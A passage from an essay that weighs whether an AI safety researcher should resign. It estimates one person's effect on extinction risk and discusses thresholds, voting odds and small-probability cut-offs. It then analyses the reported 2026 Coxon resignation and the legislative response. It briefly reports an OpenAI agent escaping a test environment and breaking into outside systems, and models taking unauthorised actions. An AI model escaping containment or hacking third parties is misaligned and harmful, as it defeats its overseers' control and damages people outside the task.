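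Kagan points out that a researcher's effect depends on the total number of people working on the problem, not on who arrived 20th. If exactly 40 people work on it, they finish two methods, and losing any one of them would leave only one method. If 47 people work on it, they still finish two, and any one of them could leave without changing that. So a researcher can be 95% sure that quitting would make no difference and still expect it to add 10 microdooms on average.

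### Slack

Kagan's argument depends on people not knowing how close the group is to a threshold. Kagan accepts that a shopper who learned that exactly 66 other people would buy a chicken that day could buy the 67th without harming any chickens. Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, replies that people often know enough about their situation to make their true chance of making a difference far smaller than 1/T.

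In Budolfson's example, Richard prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. If he ever sold more than 18,000, he would print 25,000 the next month. Kagan's formula would give each buyer a 1 in 5,000 chance of triggering 5,000 more shirts, or one shirt on average. But sales have never come near 18,000, so the chance that one purchase pushes sales past that number is almost zero. Budolfson thinks real supply chains are similar, because shops throw meat away and ranchers can feed their cattle less when market conditions are bad, so one shopper's choice doesn't reach the farm.

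The importance of slack depends on how sure people are that it exists. Suppose a safety result needs 100 people and removes 1,000 microdooms if it arrives in time, or 10 per person. The table shows how many microdooms one more person can expect to remove if the number of people who turn up is normally distributed.

| People expected | Standard deviation | Chance that one person is pivotal | Expected microdooms |
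|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 4% | 40 |
| 150 | 10 | 1 in 7 million | 0.00015 |
| 150 | 50 | 0.5% | 5 |

If the project is almost certain to have about 150 people, more than it needs, Budolfson is right that one person hardly matters. If 150 are expected but the number is much less certain, one person is worth 5 microdooms, half of an equal share. If the project is expected to have only just enough people, one person is worth four times an equal share.

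Nobody knows how many people the safety field needs or how many it will have in time, so there is little reason to assume it will have more than enough. A researcher may know much more about a particular project. If 12 people are running a test that six could finish, or if the lab will release the model regardless of the result, one person's work on that test is probably worth almost nothing. That is a reason to change projects, and perhaps to leave, but it rests on what the researcher knows about the project, not on how little one person can contribute.

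A project's spare staff also run out. If it has 150 people and needs 100, then 50 can leave without doing harm, but the 51st can't.

### The chance that one vote decides an election

Elections raise the same problem. *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?* (Gelman, Silver and Edlin, 2009) used state polls from before the 2008 presidential election to estimate the chance that one vote would decide who won. For each state, it multiplied the chance that the winner would need that state by the chance that, if so, the state's vote would be tied. The average American had a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the election. In New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado, the chance was about 1 in 10 million.

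Those chances were too small to give a selfish person a reason to vote. If the better president was worth $100 to the average American, a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the election was worth far less than a cent to the voter. But it was worth about $500 to all 300 million or so Americans together, and $3,000 if the voter lived in one of the four states where the chance was 1 in 10 million. Parfit had made the same calculation with a chance of 1 in 100 million.

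Some people put the chance as low as 10^-90, which would make voting pointless even for a saint. The philosopher Toby Ord has a short argument against such numbers, which the statistician Andrew Gelman discusses in *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive* (2024). Suppose that n people vote, the underdog has a chance u of winning, and the forecast has a single peak. The underdog could win by any of about n/2 margins, and the narrowest is the most likely. Its chance must therefore be at least the average, which is u divided by n/2, or

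2u/n

If a million people vote and the underdog has a 10% chance of winning, one vote has at least a 1 in 5 million chance of being decisive. This lower bound is useful only if the underdog has a realistic chance. As Gelman points out, the chance of a tie in California is far less than one divided by the number of voters, because hardly anyone doubts how California will vote. Elections therefore support Kagan's view when the result is uncertain and Budolfson's when it is predictable.

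The same reasoning applies to safety research. Suppose the field will probably have all the people it needs, but there is a 10% chance that it will be between one and 1,000 people short. If small shortfalls are at least as likely as large ones, the chance that it is exactly one person short is at least 1 in 10,000. If any shortfall adds ten percentage points to the risk of extinction, one more person lowers the risk by at least 10 microdooms.

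Ten microdooms is a 1 in 100,000 chance, 600 times the average voter's chance of deciding the 2008 election. Anyone who votes because they might decide the result can't consistently call 10 microdooms too small to count. But voting takes an hour and a career takes about 80,000. A 16-microdoom career in safety research therefore has about a 1 in 5 billion chance per hour of making the difference, so an hour of voting was about 80 times as likely to be decisive. An hour of research compares well with an hour of voting only because extinction is so much worse than electing the wrong president.

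### Helping without making a difference

Julia Nefsky, another philosopher, thinks a researcher may still have a reason to continue even if Budolfson is right about them and their chance of changing the outcome is zero. According to *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020), she doubts that expected value can give someone a reason to act when they have only an extremely small chance of making a difference, or a chance of making only a very small difference.

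Nefsky (2016), in *The Problem of Collective Impact*, instead rejects the assumption that people help only if they make a difference. Many people vote to help their candidate win without ever considering that their own ballot might decide the result. Nefsky thinks they are helping. But some contributions are superfluous and don't help. Roughly, a contribution can help as long as the group might still fail for lack of contributions like it. By this test, safety research can help as long as humanity might still be destroyed because too little of it was done.

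Nefsky also thinks the resulting obligation is "imperfect", meaning people must do their part often enough but not every time. A researcher with this kind of obligation could take a year off, or leave after a decade, without doing anything wrong.

Fanciullo's *What Is the Point of Helping?* addresses why anyone should care about helping if things will turn out the same either way. Whatever the answer, Nefsky's account can't support the survival argument, because someone who continues because they want to live needs their work to change the odds. Help that makes no difference could give them only a moral reason to continue.

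### Should people ignore tiny probabilities?

Some philosophers think we should round very small probabilities down to zero. In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, Monton (2019) argues for doing this whatever is at stake, because it avoids the conclusions of two puzzles. In the St. Petersburg game, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. The prize is $2 if that happens on the first toss, and doubles with every extra toss. Each possible toss adds $1 to the expected prize, so the total is infinite, and a person who always maximises expected value should give everything they own to play, even though they would win $4 or less three times out of four. In Pascal's Mugging, a stranger asks for your wallet and promises an astronomical reward. A person who maximises expected value should hand over the wallet if the promised reward is large enough, however unlikely the stranger is to be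 honest.

This is a serious objection to some arguments about extinction. People sometimes multiply a microdoom by the number of lives that might ever exist, which can be 10^30 or more. Even a 10^-20 chance of preventing extinction would then seem better than saving a thousand people for certain. Someone who finds this absurd has good reason to doubt the method.

But one researcher's effect is not nearly that unlikely. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* gives 10^-20 as an example of a probability that people are tempted to ignore. Ten microdooms is 10^-5, which is a million billion times larger. It also comes to 80,000 expected deaths among people now alive, so the calculation doesn't depend on astronomical stakes.

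A much higher cut-off would exclude one researcher's chance of making a difference. In the eighteenth century, the naturalist Buffon proposed ignoring chances below 1 in 10,000. He chose that figure because it was roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day, which men of that age don't worry about. A 1 in 10,000 chance of preventing extinction is 100 microdooms, more than most estimates for a safety career. But an American has about the same chance of dying on the roads within ten months, and people do take precautions against that.

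Ten microdooms is about one month of that traffic risk, and 50 microdooms is about five months. Governments regulate car design to reduce risks of this size, and parents pay extra for safer cars. For someone who makes 1,000 trips a year, the risk on each trip is about one in eight million, but most people still put on a seat belt.

*Some thoughts on fanaticism* warns against using seat belts to show that people should act on very small chances in general. People commit to wearing seat belts to reduce their overall risk from driving, which is not so small. They might be right to do that and still be right to refuse a large sacrifice for a one-in-a-million chance of an enormous benefit. This is a good point, because putting on a seat belt takes two seconds and a career takes decades. But it only bears on how much to give up for a small chance, and doesn't make the chance zero.

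The example also raises a problem for using a cut-off. A 40-year career has about 8,800 working days, so if the whole career removes 16 microdooms, one day removes about 0.002. A cut-off of one in a million would treat each day's contribution as zero, even though the career as a whole would count in full. A person deciding each morning whether to go to work would then never count the reduction in risk as a reason to go. It seems more sensible to apply the cut-off to the whole plan, as people do with seat belts, but then quitting usually means giving up several microdooms, which is above the cut-off.

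Philosophers call a risk small enough to ignore "de minimis". Smith, in *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, accepts that such risks are hard to fit into decision theory, and proposes to measure them by "normic" risk instead of probability. Normic risk depends, roughly, on how abnormal things would have to be for the bad outcome to happen. For example, any given lottery ticket is very unlikely to win, but nothing abnormal has to happen for it to win. Nothing abnormal would have to happen for a researcher to notice a flaw that everyone else had missed, either. On Smith's view, such an effect might therefore count even if its probability is very low.

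A more practical defence of ignoring small risks is that nobody has time to weigh them all. Going for a walk might lead to a fall, and staying at home might slightly damage the heart. Hiller, in *Individual Climate Risks at the Bounds of Rationality*, argues that it is appropriate to ignore many small risks. Limited attention does excuse people from calculating the risks of a walk, but it is a weak excuse for a researcher who has already spent months wondering whether to resign.

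### What happens if everyone rounds down

Suppose that 10,000 safety researchers each remove 10 microdooms, and that their effects add up. Together they lower the risk of extinction by 100,000 microdooms, or ten percentage points. Now suppose that they all follow Buffon and ignore any effect below 100 microdooms. Each concludes that leaving would make no difference to the risk, and so leaves for a slightly more pleasant job. Once they have all left, the risk is ten percentage points higher, which adds 800 million expected deaths.

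These researchers lose ten percentage points purely by rounding a very small chance to zero, even if they care about strangers as much as about themselves. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each builder knew what their work did to everyone else and took the money.

Because the effects add up, each researcher's departure raises the risk by 10 microdooms whether the others stay or go. A defender of rounding could correctly say that no researcher controls the other 9,999, so none could prevent the whole ten-point increase alone. But each could prevent 10 microdooms of it, and if each person's effect were really zero, the total would be zero too.

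Diminishing returns make rounding to zero more dangerous. In the logarithmic model, each departure does more damage than the one before. If everyone in a field of 1,100 people considered only the damage from the first departure, they would underestimate the damage from everyone leaving by a factor of seven, because the average contribution is seven times the marginal one.

This argument works against a general rule of ignoring small chances. It doesn't show that any particular researcher should stay, since 10 microdooms might be worth less than what that person could do elsewhere. It also assumes the 10 microdooms are real.

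### When nobody knows the number

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, raised the other complaint in a 2011 post, *Why We Can't Take Expected Value Estimates Literally*. He objected to rough estimates with a lot of room for error, whatever the probabilities in them. If a rough calculation makes a project look extraordinarily good, the calculation is more likely to be wrong than the project is to be that unusual. He therefore recommended combining the estimate with what we would have expected without it, and giving less weight to less certain estimates.

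There is a simple formula for this when both the estimate and the prior expectation follow normal distributions. Let m be the effect we expected beforehand and s our uncertainty about it. Let x be the new estimate and e its likely error, with s and e both measured as standard deviations. Then

adjusted estimate = (m/s² + x/e²) / (1/s² + 1/e²)

Suppose that, before seeing any models, a researcher expected a safety career to remove 1 microdoom, give or take 5. The logarithmic model gives an estimate of 16. If the likely error in that estimate is 5, the adjusted estimate is 8.5 microdooms. If the error is 20, which seems more realistic, the adjusted estimate is only 1.9. A larger estimate can have less effect if its likely error is also larger. The Pareto model's mean for 2023 was 286 microdooms, and with a likely error of 300, the adjusted estimate is 1.1.

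Heeding Karnofsky's warning could easily cut the estimate for a safety career by a factor of eight or more, but not to zero. Even a researcher who expected exactly zero before seeing the estimate of 16 microdooms, with an error of 20, would afterward expect about 0.9, which is equivalent to more than 7,000 expected deaths prevented.

The result could be negative, though. If the researcher began by suspecting that safety work does slightly more harm than good, and expected a career to add 2 microdooms, the same estimate would lower that to 0.9, and they should want to quit. The prior expectation therefore matters a great deal, but it is hard to choose because nobody can check earlier safety careers against outcomes.

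A small effect and an uncertain one call for different responses. If the estimated effect is small but well established, a researcher can only multiply it by what is at stake and compare the result with their other options. If the estimate is uncertain, finding out more before resigning may be worthwhile. They could ask whether the lab changed anything because of their last three results, or who would take over their project and how long that would take. A few weeks of asking such questions might change their estimate tenfold, or change its sign.

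## Can one resignation change what others do?

The estimates so far count only the work that a researcher stops doing by quitting. Colleagues, journalists and politicians may also react, and the sociologist Mark Granovetter explained in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) why such reactions are hard to predict. In his model, each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must act before that person will. His main example was a riot, but the model also fits strikes and resignations.

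Suppose each of 100 researchers at a lab will resign once a certain number of colleagues have, and these thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The researcher with a threshold of 0 resigns first, which is enough for the researcher with a threshold of 1, and so on until all 100 have gone. Now suppose the researcher with a threshold of 1 has a threshold of 2 instead. The first researcher still resigns, but nobody is willing to be second, so the other 99 stay. This change raises the average threshold from 49.5 to 49.51. A journalist would probably think the first lab was full of rebels and the second had just one, although their staff are almost identical.

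One person's influence therefore depends on everyone else's thresholds. In the first lab, if the researcher with a threshold of 40 decided to stay whatever happened, only 40 people would resign, and that decision would keep 59 others in their jobs. The researcher with a threshold of 99 influences nobody. If the lab had a second researcher with a threshold of 1, either of the two could stay and everyone else would still resign.

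Granovetter found the same sudden jumps when thresholds follow a normal distribution. If the average threshold among 100 people is 25 and the standard deviation is 12, about four people act. If it is 13, nearly everyone does. Nobody could measure the thresholds of people in a lab that precisely, and people may not know their own until they have crossed them.

Most resignations probably lead to few others or none. If each one prompts R more on average, and R is below 1, the expected total, including the first, is 1/(1 − R). That is 1.25 resignations if R is 0.2, and ten if R is 0.9. But at the earlier estimate of 0.07 microdooms a year for each person who leaves capabilities work, ten departures would remove only about 0.7 microdooms a year. To have a large effect on the odds, a resignation would have to lead to mass departures or change what labs and governments do.

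### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 is the best recent test. Coxon, 27, worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. That made him a capabilities researcher, unlike most people who had publicly left labs over safety. He had joined Anthropic from OpenAI only four months earlier and left before any of his Anthropic equity vested, though he told Axios he still had OpenAI equity. He also said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he worried about what it would do later, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners".

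Coxon announced his departure in seven posts on X. He wrote that OpenAI's staff had not grasped the stakes, and that Anthropic's staff had, but were racing because they trusted nobody else to act responsibly. *I Agree With Jacob*, by the blogger paddo (2026), says Coxon suggested that the remedy might include a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* adds that he was leaving the industry, and that he called the labs' safety work inadequate to the pressure on it, but not fake.

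He also urged researchers at the labs to think about what the next few years would feel like and to "take this moment to call for different conditions". Nolan describes this as a call to follow his lead. But people can call for different conditions without resigning, and the colleagues who answered him most prominently did so as employees.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, began his reply with "Jacob is correct here". He put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes him as writing that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He said researchers had no reliable way to align AI systems, only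 methods to nudge them towards better behaviour. A third Anthropic researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CNN on 13 September that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. The day before, he had published an essay in favour of "pacing" AI, by which he did not mean halting training. In paddo's view, Amodei's agreement "cost nothing and changed nothing", because the company kept building.

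The first post spread very quickly. Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, although X counts views, and one person can account for several. Axios put the figure at over 115 million on 9 September, and paddo put it at 169 million on 13 September. Osterhout (2026) still gave 169 million in *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity*, published on 15 September, so most of the spread was over within a week.

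### From the posts to the bills

Politicians responded within two days. The Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and a former Treasury minister in Britain called for a multinational treaty on superintelligence (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*). On 11 September, Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that one House Democrat wanted Congress to "act with urgency". Senator Bernie Sanders arranged a private briefing on 16 September for senators of both parties, and the planned speakers included Geoffrey Hinton and Ajeya Cotra (Stan, 2026, *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*).

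Others resisted. House Speaker Mike Johnson indicated that the House would do nothing about AI before a six-week recess, and President Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent criticised alarm without solutions on 3 October, but he also said that the labs must take responsibility for their risks and that the United States would propose a warning system with China for AI incidents (Stan, 2026, *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*).

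Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI forecaster, then told a Senate subcommittee on 30 September that companies might automate AI research "any year now". According to *It’s ‘more likely than not’ humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026), Coxon testified to the New York City Council on 5 October, at a hearing where OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google could not say how large the risk was.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), in the newsletter *Transformer*, compares three serious bills on frontier AI that members of Congress had put forward by early December. None of them is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to have AI models evaluated, and would let the government block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and would set no binding federal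 safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

### How much of this did Coxon cause?

It would be easy to credit Coxon with all of this, but much of it had begun before he resigned.

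| Development | Before 8 September | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in July | Revised by December |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill on testing AI systems | Already introduced | Sponsors pressed for a vote in mid-September |
| Sanders's ban on superintelligence | Sanders was already drafting a bill to pause AI | Proposed, with prison sentences of up to 20 years |
| MONITOR Act | No bill | Introduced in December |
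| SAFE AI Act | No bill | Discussion draft published in December |

The original FRONTIER Act already required large developers to undergo independent audits, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

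Congress had another reason to act. In July an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and broke into several outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI admitted responsibility on 21 July, and Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill on testing frontier models the same day, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). When Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their own bill a week after Coxon's posts, they cited AI agents hacking into public websites. Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* links Sanders's ban to the same worry. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties, much like the Hugging Face incident.

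Some insiders issued warnings before Coxon's posts. Two days earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. A few hours before the posts, Aidan Clark, an OpenAI vice-president of research, publicly wondered whether things were moving too fast, according to Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026). People who see the same alarming results may speak out in the same week without influencing one another.

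Coxon's resignation most clearly affected what his colleagues said. Hubinger and Marks were answering him, and they probably would not have written those replies that night if he had not posted. The resignation also led to his testimony in New York. It plausibly prompted some politicians to make statements sooner and gave sponsors of existing bills a better chance of being heard. Solender reported that several new bipartisan efforts appeared within a week and that the warnings revived existing proposals. It is much less clear whether the December bills would have been weaker or later without him, because Democrats had also won control of Congress in the meantime.

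The evidence that he led others to resign is weaker still. *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？*, from the Chinese newsletter 不懂经 (2026), described a steady stream of departures in early October, but its author had written about the same trend two months earlier. The article summarises *New York* magazine's interviews with eight former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They had left in different years and for different reasons, including military contracts and a belief that they could study unemployment better from outside. One planned to stop taking part, resign and probably tell everyone, but had no idea what to do after that.

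Polls don't settle it either. In December, *Transformer* published a poll in which voters wanted the next president to support an AI slowdown, but nobody can tell how much opinion had moved without results for the same question from before September. Opinion was already moving on the related issue of new data centres, which most Americans had turned against by the spring. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey that Lichtenberg cites, 64% said it was not good to build them rapidly.

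### The same message, with less reach

Several better-known people had left labs with much the same warning.

| Person | Left | Role | Views of the announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | Google, May 2023 | Pioneer of neural networks | Announced through *The New York Times* |
| Jan Leike | OpenAI, May 2024 | Head of alignment research | 6.1 million |
| Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic, February 2026 | Safeguards researcher | About 1 million in two days |
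| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic, September 2026 | Pretraining researcher | 169 million in five days |

Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and Sharma wrote that the world was in peril. Coxon was the least senior of the four, so seniority doesn't explain his reach.

According to paddo, the replies made the difference. Employers had stayed silent about earlier leavers, but a senior colleague publicly confirmed Coxon's claim and put a number on it. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* also describes the warning as "vastly more explosive" after Hubinger's post. Lichtenberg puts more weight on timing. When Hinton left Google, ChatGPT was five months old and there was no public backlash to build on. By September 2026, many Americans were angry about data centres and electricity prices.

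These explanations are compatible, and a single case can't separate them. Sharma's resignation came just as opinion on data centres was turning but drew only about a million views, so public hostility alone was probably not enough. But Anthropic's staff may have been willing to reply because of the summer's hacks and because they had spoken out together in July.

Lichtenberg also offers a less flattering explanation. In an availability cascade, a term from the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, a claim seems more plausible the more often people hear it, which leads them to repeat it. In an information cascade, people sensibly copy those who chose before them. For example, someone who sees two strangers walk out of a restaurant may leave too, even though the food smells fine. Arbitrary events, such as which accounts share a post first, can start either kind of cascade.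 A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so 169 million views are no evidence that Coxon was more likely to be right than Sharma.

Hubinger and Marks, however, worked inside the lab and could check Coxon's description against what they knew, so they were doing more than copying. Their agreement is evidence about what Anthropic's staff believe, though the 10% is still one person's judgement.

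Views in the first week are also a poor measure of influence. Senators still wanted briefings from Hinton three years after he left Google. Kokotajlo testified to the Senate two years after leaving OpenAI in 2024, and said he had left partly so that he could speak more freely (Kokotajlo, 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). He had refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although refusing put his vested equity at risk. After journalists reported on these agreements, OpenAI released former employees from them. Besides adding one to the number of people who had left, Kokotajlo made it less risky for later leavers to speak, which probably lowered their thresholds in Granovetter's sense.

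A resignation that nobody hears about can't change what others do. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project at the end of 1944, when he learned that Germany had given up trying to build an atomic bomb. As he recalled in *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985), he agreed not to discuss his reasons with colleagues, and the official story was that he was worried about his wife in Poland. Nobody followed him, and the project tested a bomb less than seven months later. Rotblat thought many of the others had stayed out of scientific curiosity, planning to debate the bomb's use once they knew it worked. His influence came later, when he helped found the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed arms control. He shared the Nobel Peace Prize with them in 1995.

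### What a public resignation might be worth

These cases suggest that a public resignation has a small chance of a large effect. Suppose a strong law would lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point, or 10,000 microdooms, and a resignation as prominent as Coxon's makes the law half a percentage point more likely. The resignation would then lower the risk by an expected 50 microdooms, about three times as much as a whole safety career in today's field.

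But somebody else might soon have set off the same reaction. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, compares earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground, which dried out in 2026 as AI made rapid progress and agents escaped from tests. If he is right, another warning would probably have had a similar effect. One candidate is Kokotajlo's appearance on Joe Rogan's very popular podcast, on the same day as Coxon's posts. If four-fifths of the effect would have happened anyway, ten microdooms remain.

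A researcher considering quitting can't count on publicity, either. If one public resignation in 50 spreads like Coxon's, the expected effect of resigning publicly is 0.2 microdooms, about the same as the direct effect of leaving capabilities work for three years. All these inputs are guesses, but they show that a small chance of influencing a law can matter as much as the work a person stops doing, even though a resignation will most likely change very little.

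Preparation may make a resignation more likely to influence others. Eighteen minutes before Coxon's first post, *The Wall Street Journal* published an exclusive story quoting him, and three accounts that follow AI policy shared the post within 15 minutes, according to paddo. Lambert suspects that Coxon had asked safety groups to help spread it, and considers this normal practice. Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, calls the departure part of an orchestrated campaign by a network that Coxon had belonged to before he worked at either lab.

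If Goertzel is right, outsiders can learn less about the labs from Coxon's resignation, because Coxon was already frightened on arrival and did not become so there. It would also be less of an individual act, because other people helped turn the resignation into news, although Coxon alone gave up the equity. A researcher without such contacts should expect to reach fewer people. None of this affects what Hubinger and Marks confirmed, and Lambert thinks nobody involved expected the post to spread so far.

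### Acting together

When most of a lab's staff threaten to leave at once, their influence doesn't depend on happening to get attention on X. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the board reinstated him and resigned. Altman was back within five days, and most of the board had left.

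The threat worked for reasons that don't apply to one person. A lab can fill one post in a few months, but it can't replace nine-tenths of its staff. The employees also wanted something specific from people who could grant it immediately. They risked little, because each could see that hundreds of others had signed and that another job was waiting, and none of them had to leave.

But they were trying to get their chief executive back, not to slow AI down, and many stood to gain from a planned share sale that the crisis had put in doubt. A walkout for safety would require people to act against their financial interests, so their thresholds for joining would probably be much higher.

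Lab employees acted together for safety in July 2026, when they signed the "Pacing the Frontier" petition. The signatories, more than 1,100 by Lichtenberg's count and more than 1,300 by Nolan's, included Anthropic co-founders and Pachocki. Nolan reports that growing concern among staff was part of the reason OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training while they investigated their models' unauthorised actions. But OpenAI began training a significantly more powerful model on 28 August.

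The signatories had not threatened to do anything if they were ignored, and they had addressed a government reluctant to regulate. Still, they may have influenced what came later. According to Hashim and colleagues, the SAFE AI Act is the first bill to deal directly with pacing. The July petition had called for pacing before either Coxon or Amodei wrote about slowing down.

A petition can fail even with many signatures. In July 1945 about 70 Manhattan Project scientists signed a petition by the physicist Leo Szilard to ask President Truman to give Japan a chance to surrender before using the bomb. Truman did not see it before the bombing of Hiroshima. Like the signatories of 2026, the scientists made a request without threatening anything, and by then they had already built the bomb they were worried about.

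Staff who want more leverage could make a conditional pledge. In Granovetter's second lab, where nobody has a threshold of 1, only one researcher resigns. The researchers could instead sign a promise to resign that takes effect only if at least 51 people sign it. Each signatory would then leave with at least 50 others, so everyone with a threshold of 50 or less could safely sign. Exactly 51 people have thresholds that low, so the pledge takes effect. Their resignations are enough for the researcher with a threshold of 51, and the rest follow one by one. This works without lowering anyone's threshold because nobody has to be the second to leave. In practice, some signatories might break their promise, and an employer might find out who had signed before the number reached 51.

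Quiet departures make this kind of action harder. Suppose the ten researchers with the lowest thresholds in the first lab leave for other jobs over a year without saying why. The lowest remaining threshold is 10, so nobody is willing to start a walkout that everyone would have joined before the ten left. If the ten had announced their reasons, the researcher with a threshold of 10 would have left next.

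### Did Coxon's resignation do harm?

Lambert thinks the episode was "very bad for the AI ecosystem". He believes Coxon acted sincerely, but considers extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing and would rather talk about cyberattacks and biological weapons. In his view, the uproar has pushed opinion towards the extremes. People who want faster progress can now dismiss all safety work as a delusion of "doomers", and it has become harder to take AI's risks seriously without predicting the end of the world. He also fears severe restrictions on openly available models, which many organisations need to defend against attacks.

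If extinction is as unlikely as Lambert thinks, Coxon could hardly have changed its probability, and any harm from the resignation would be of another kind. For people who share Coxon's fears, the most relevant part of Lambert's argument is polarisation, because a US safety law will probably need votes from both parties. Trump's "hoax" post supports Lambert here. But Cruz was alarmed, Hawley wanted a vote, and the SAFE AI Act, the strictest of the three December bills, has one Republican sponsor. By December the White House had also told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the year. These events suggest that the episode did not turn safety into a cause for only one party, though a single Republican sponsor is weak evidence.

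A resignation may also do harm by removing someone who would have argued for caution inside the lab. The economist Albert Hirschman described the general problem in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People who dislike what an organisation is doing can leave or complain, and those who care most are often the first to leave, so the organisation loses the members who would have complained most effectively. If a lab's most worried researchers resign, those who remain will be less worried on average, and the people who decide whether the next model is safe to release may be less worried too.

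For Coxon this loss was probably small. He had been at Anthropic for four months and did not run a team. The political scientist Ian Bremmer, who said Coxon had been there only six weeks, was surprised that he could reach "such a definitive conclusion" so quickly. Bremmer overlooked Coxon's nearly three years at OpenAI, but he was right that Coxon was new to Anthropic, and a recent recruit has little influence over a company's decisions. Hubinger's departure would be a much larger loss.

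Staying is useful only if the person speaks up and somebody acts on what they say. According to 不懂经, former employees told *New York* that managers listened carefully and promised change, but then did nothing. Hirschman saw the same pattern among American officials who privately opposed the Vietnam War and stayed in government. Colleagues came to treat them as official dissenters, whose objections were expected and could therefore be discounted. Such a person may feel a duty to stay while having no more effect than someone who has left.

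The prospect of a resignation can make people listen, but a researcher loses that leverage after leaving. A senior researcher who has never ruled out leaving may therefore win more concessions from an employer than one who has already left or clearly never will.

People who quit and people who stay also face different suspicions when they speak in public. Some people took Hubinger's warning for marketing, because Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public and calling a product dangerous also implies that it is powerful. That charge was harder to make against Coxon, who had given up his Anthropic equity, so critics called him inexperienced or an activist instead. The two were more convincing together, because Coxon had given up money for his beliefs and Hubinger was in a position to know whether Coxon's account was accurate. Coxon's resignation gave Hubinger something to confirm, and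 without that confirmation Coxon might have reached about as many people as Sharma did.

### Paul Christiano joins OpenAI's board

The day after Coxon's posts, Paul Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, though his fears were much like Coxon's. Christiano had led alignment research at the company from 2017 to 2021. If people build superintelligence without better alignment, he wrote, "I expect we will permanently lose control of it", and most people could die.

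According to the OpenAI Foundation, Christiano also joined its Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety and security practices across OpenAI. He is only a non-voting observer on the company's board. In the announcement, he called alignment "a difficult technical problem" and said the committee's job was more challenging than ever.

A committee member may be able to do things they couldn't do by resigning, such as ask for test results before a release or argue for delaying it. But Christiano is one of several members, and the committee's decisions matter only if the company would otherwise have done something more dangerous. His presence could also reassure the public more than it restrains OpenAI. The appointment alone doesn't show which effect will be larger.

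Earlier departures may have helped create the opening. OpenAI (2024) announced its first Safety and Security Committee on 28 May 2024, the same month Leike left. The timing suggests a response to the criticism, though OpenAI may already have been planning the committee. Altman was one of the four directors who led it at first, but the present committee belongs to the nonprofit's board and its chair is Zico Kolter, an outside computer scientist.

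Christiano's own departure in 2021 may have mattered more. After leaving, he founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and then worked on testing frontier models for the US government. In its announcement, the foundation praises him as an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate, a reputation he could hardly have earned as an employee. So a researcher who leaves a lab can come back with more authority, if the lab still wants to hear from them and there is enough time.

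His return gives OpenAI a well-informed critic on its safety committee, but it also deprives the government of his help in testing the models of OpenAI and all its rivals. Christiano is still a senior technical adviser at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but he will now recuse himself from all evaluations of models and from everything to do with OpenAI.

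## Should a researcher choose as if deciding for everyone in the same position?

Some people believe that a researcher deciding whether to quit is in effect also deciding for others who reason the same way, even if none of them influences the others.

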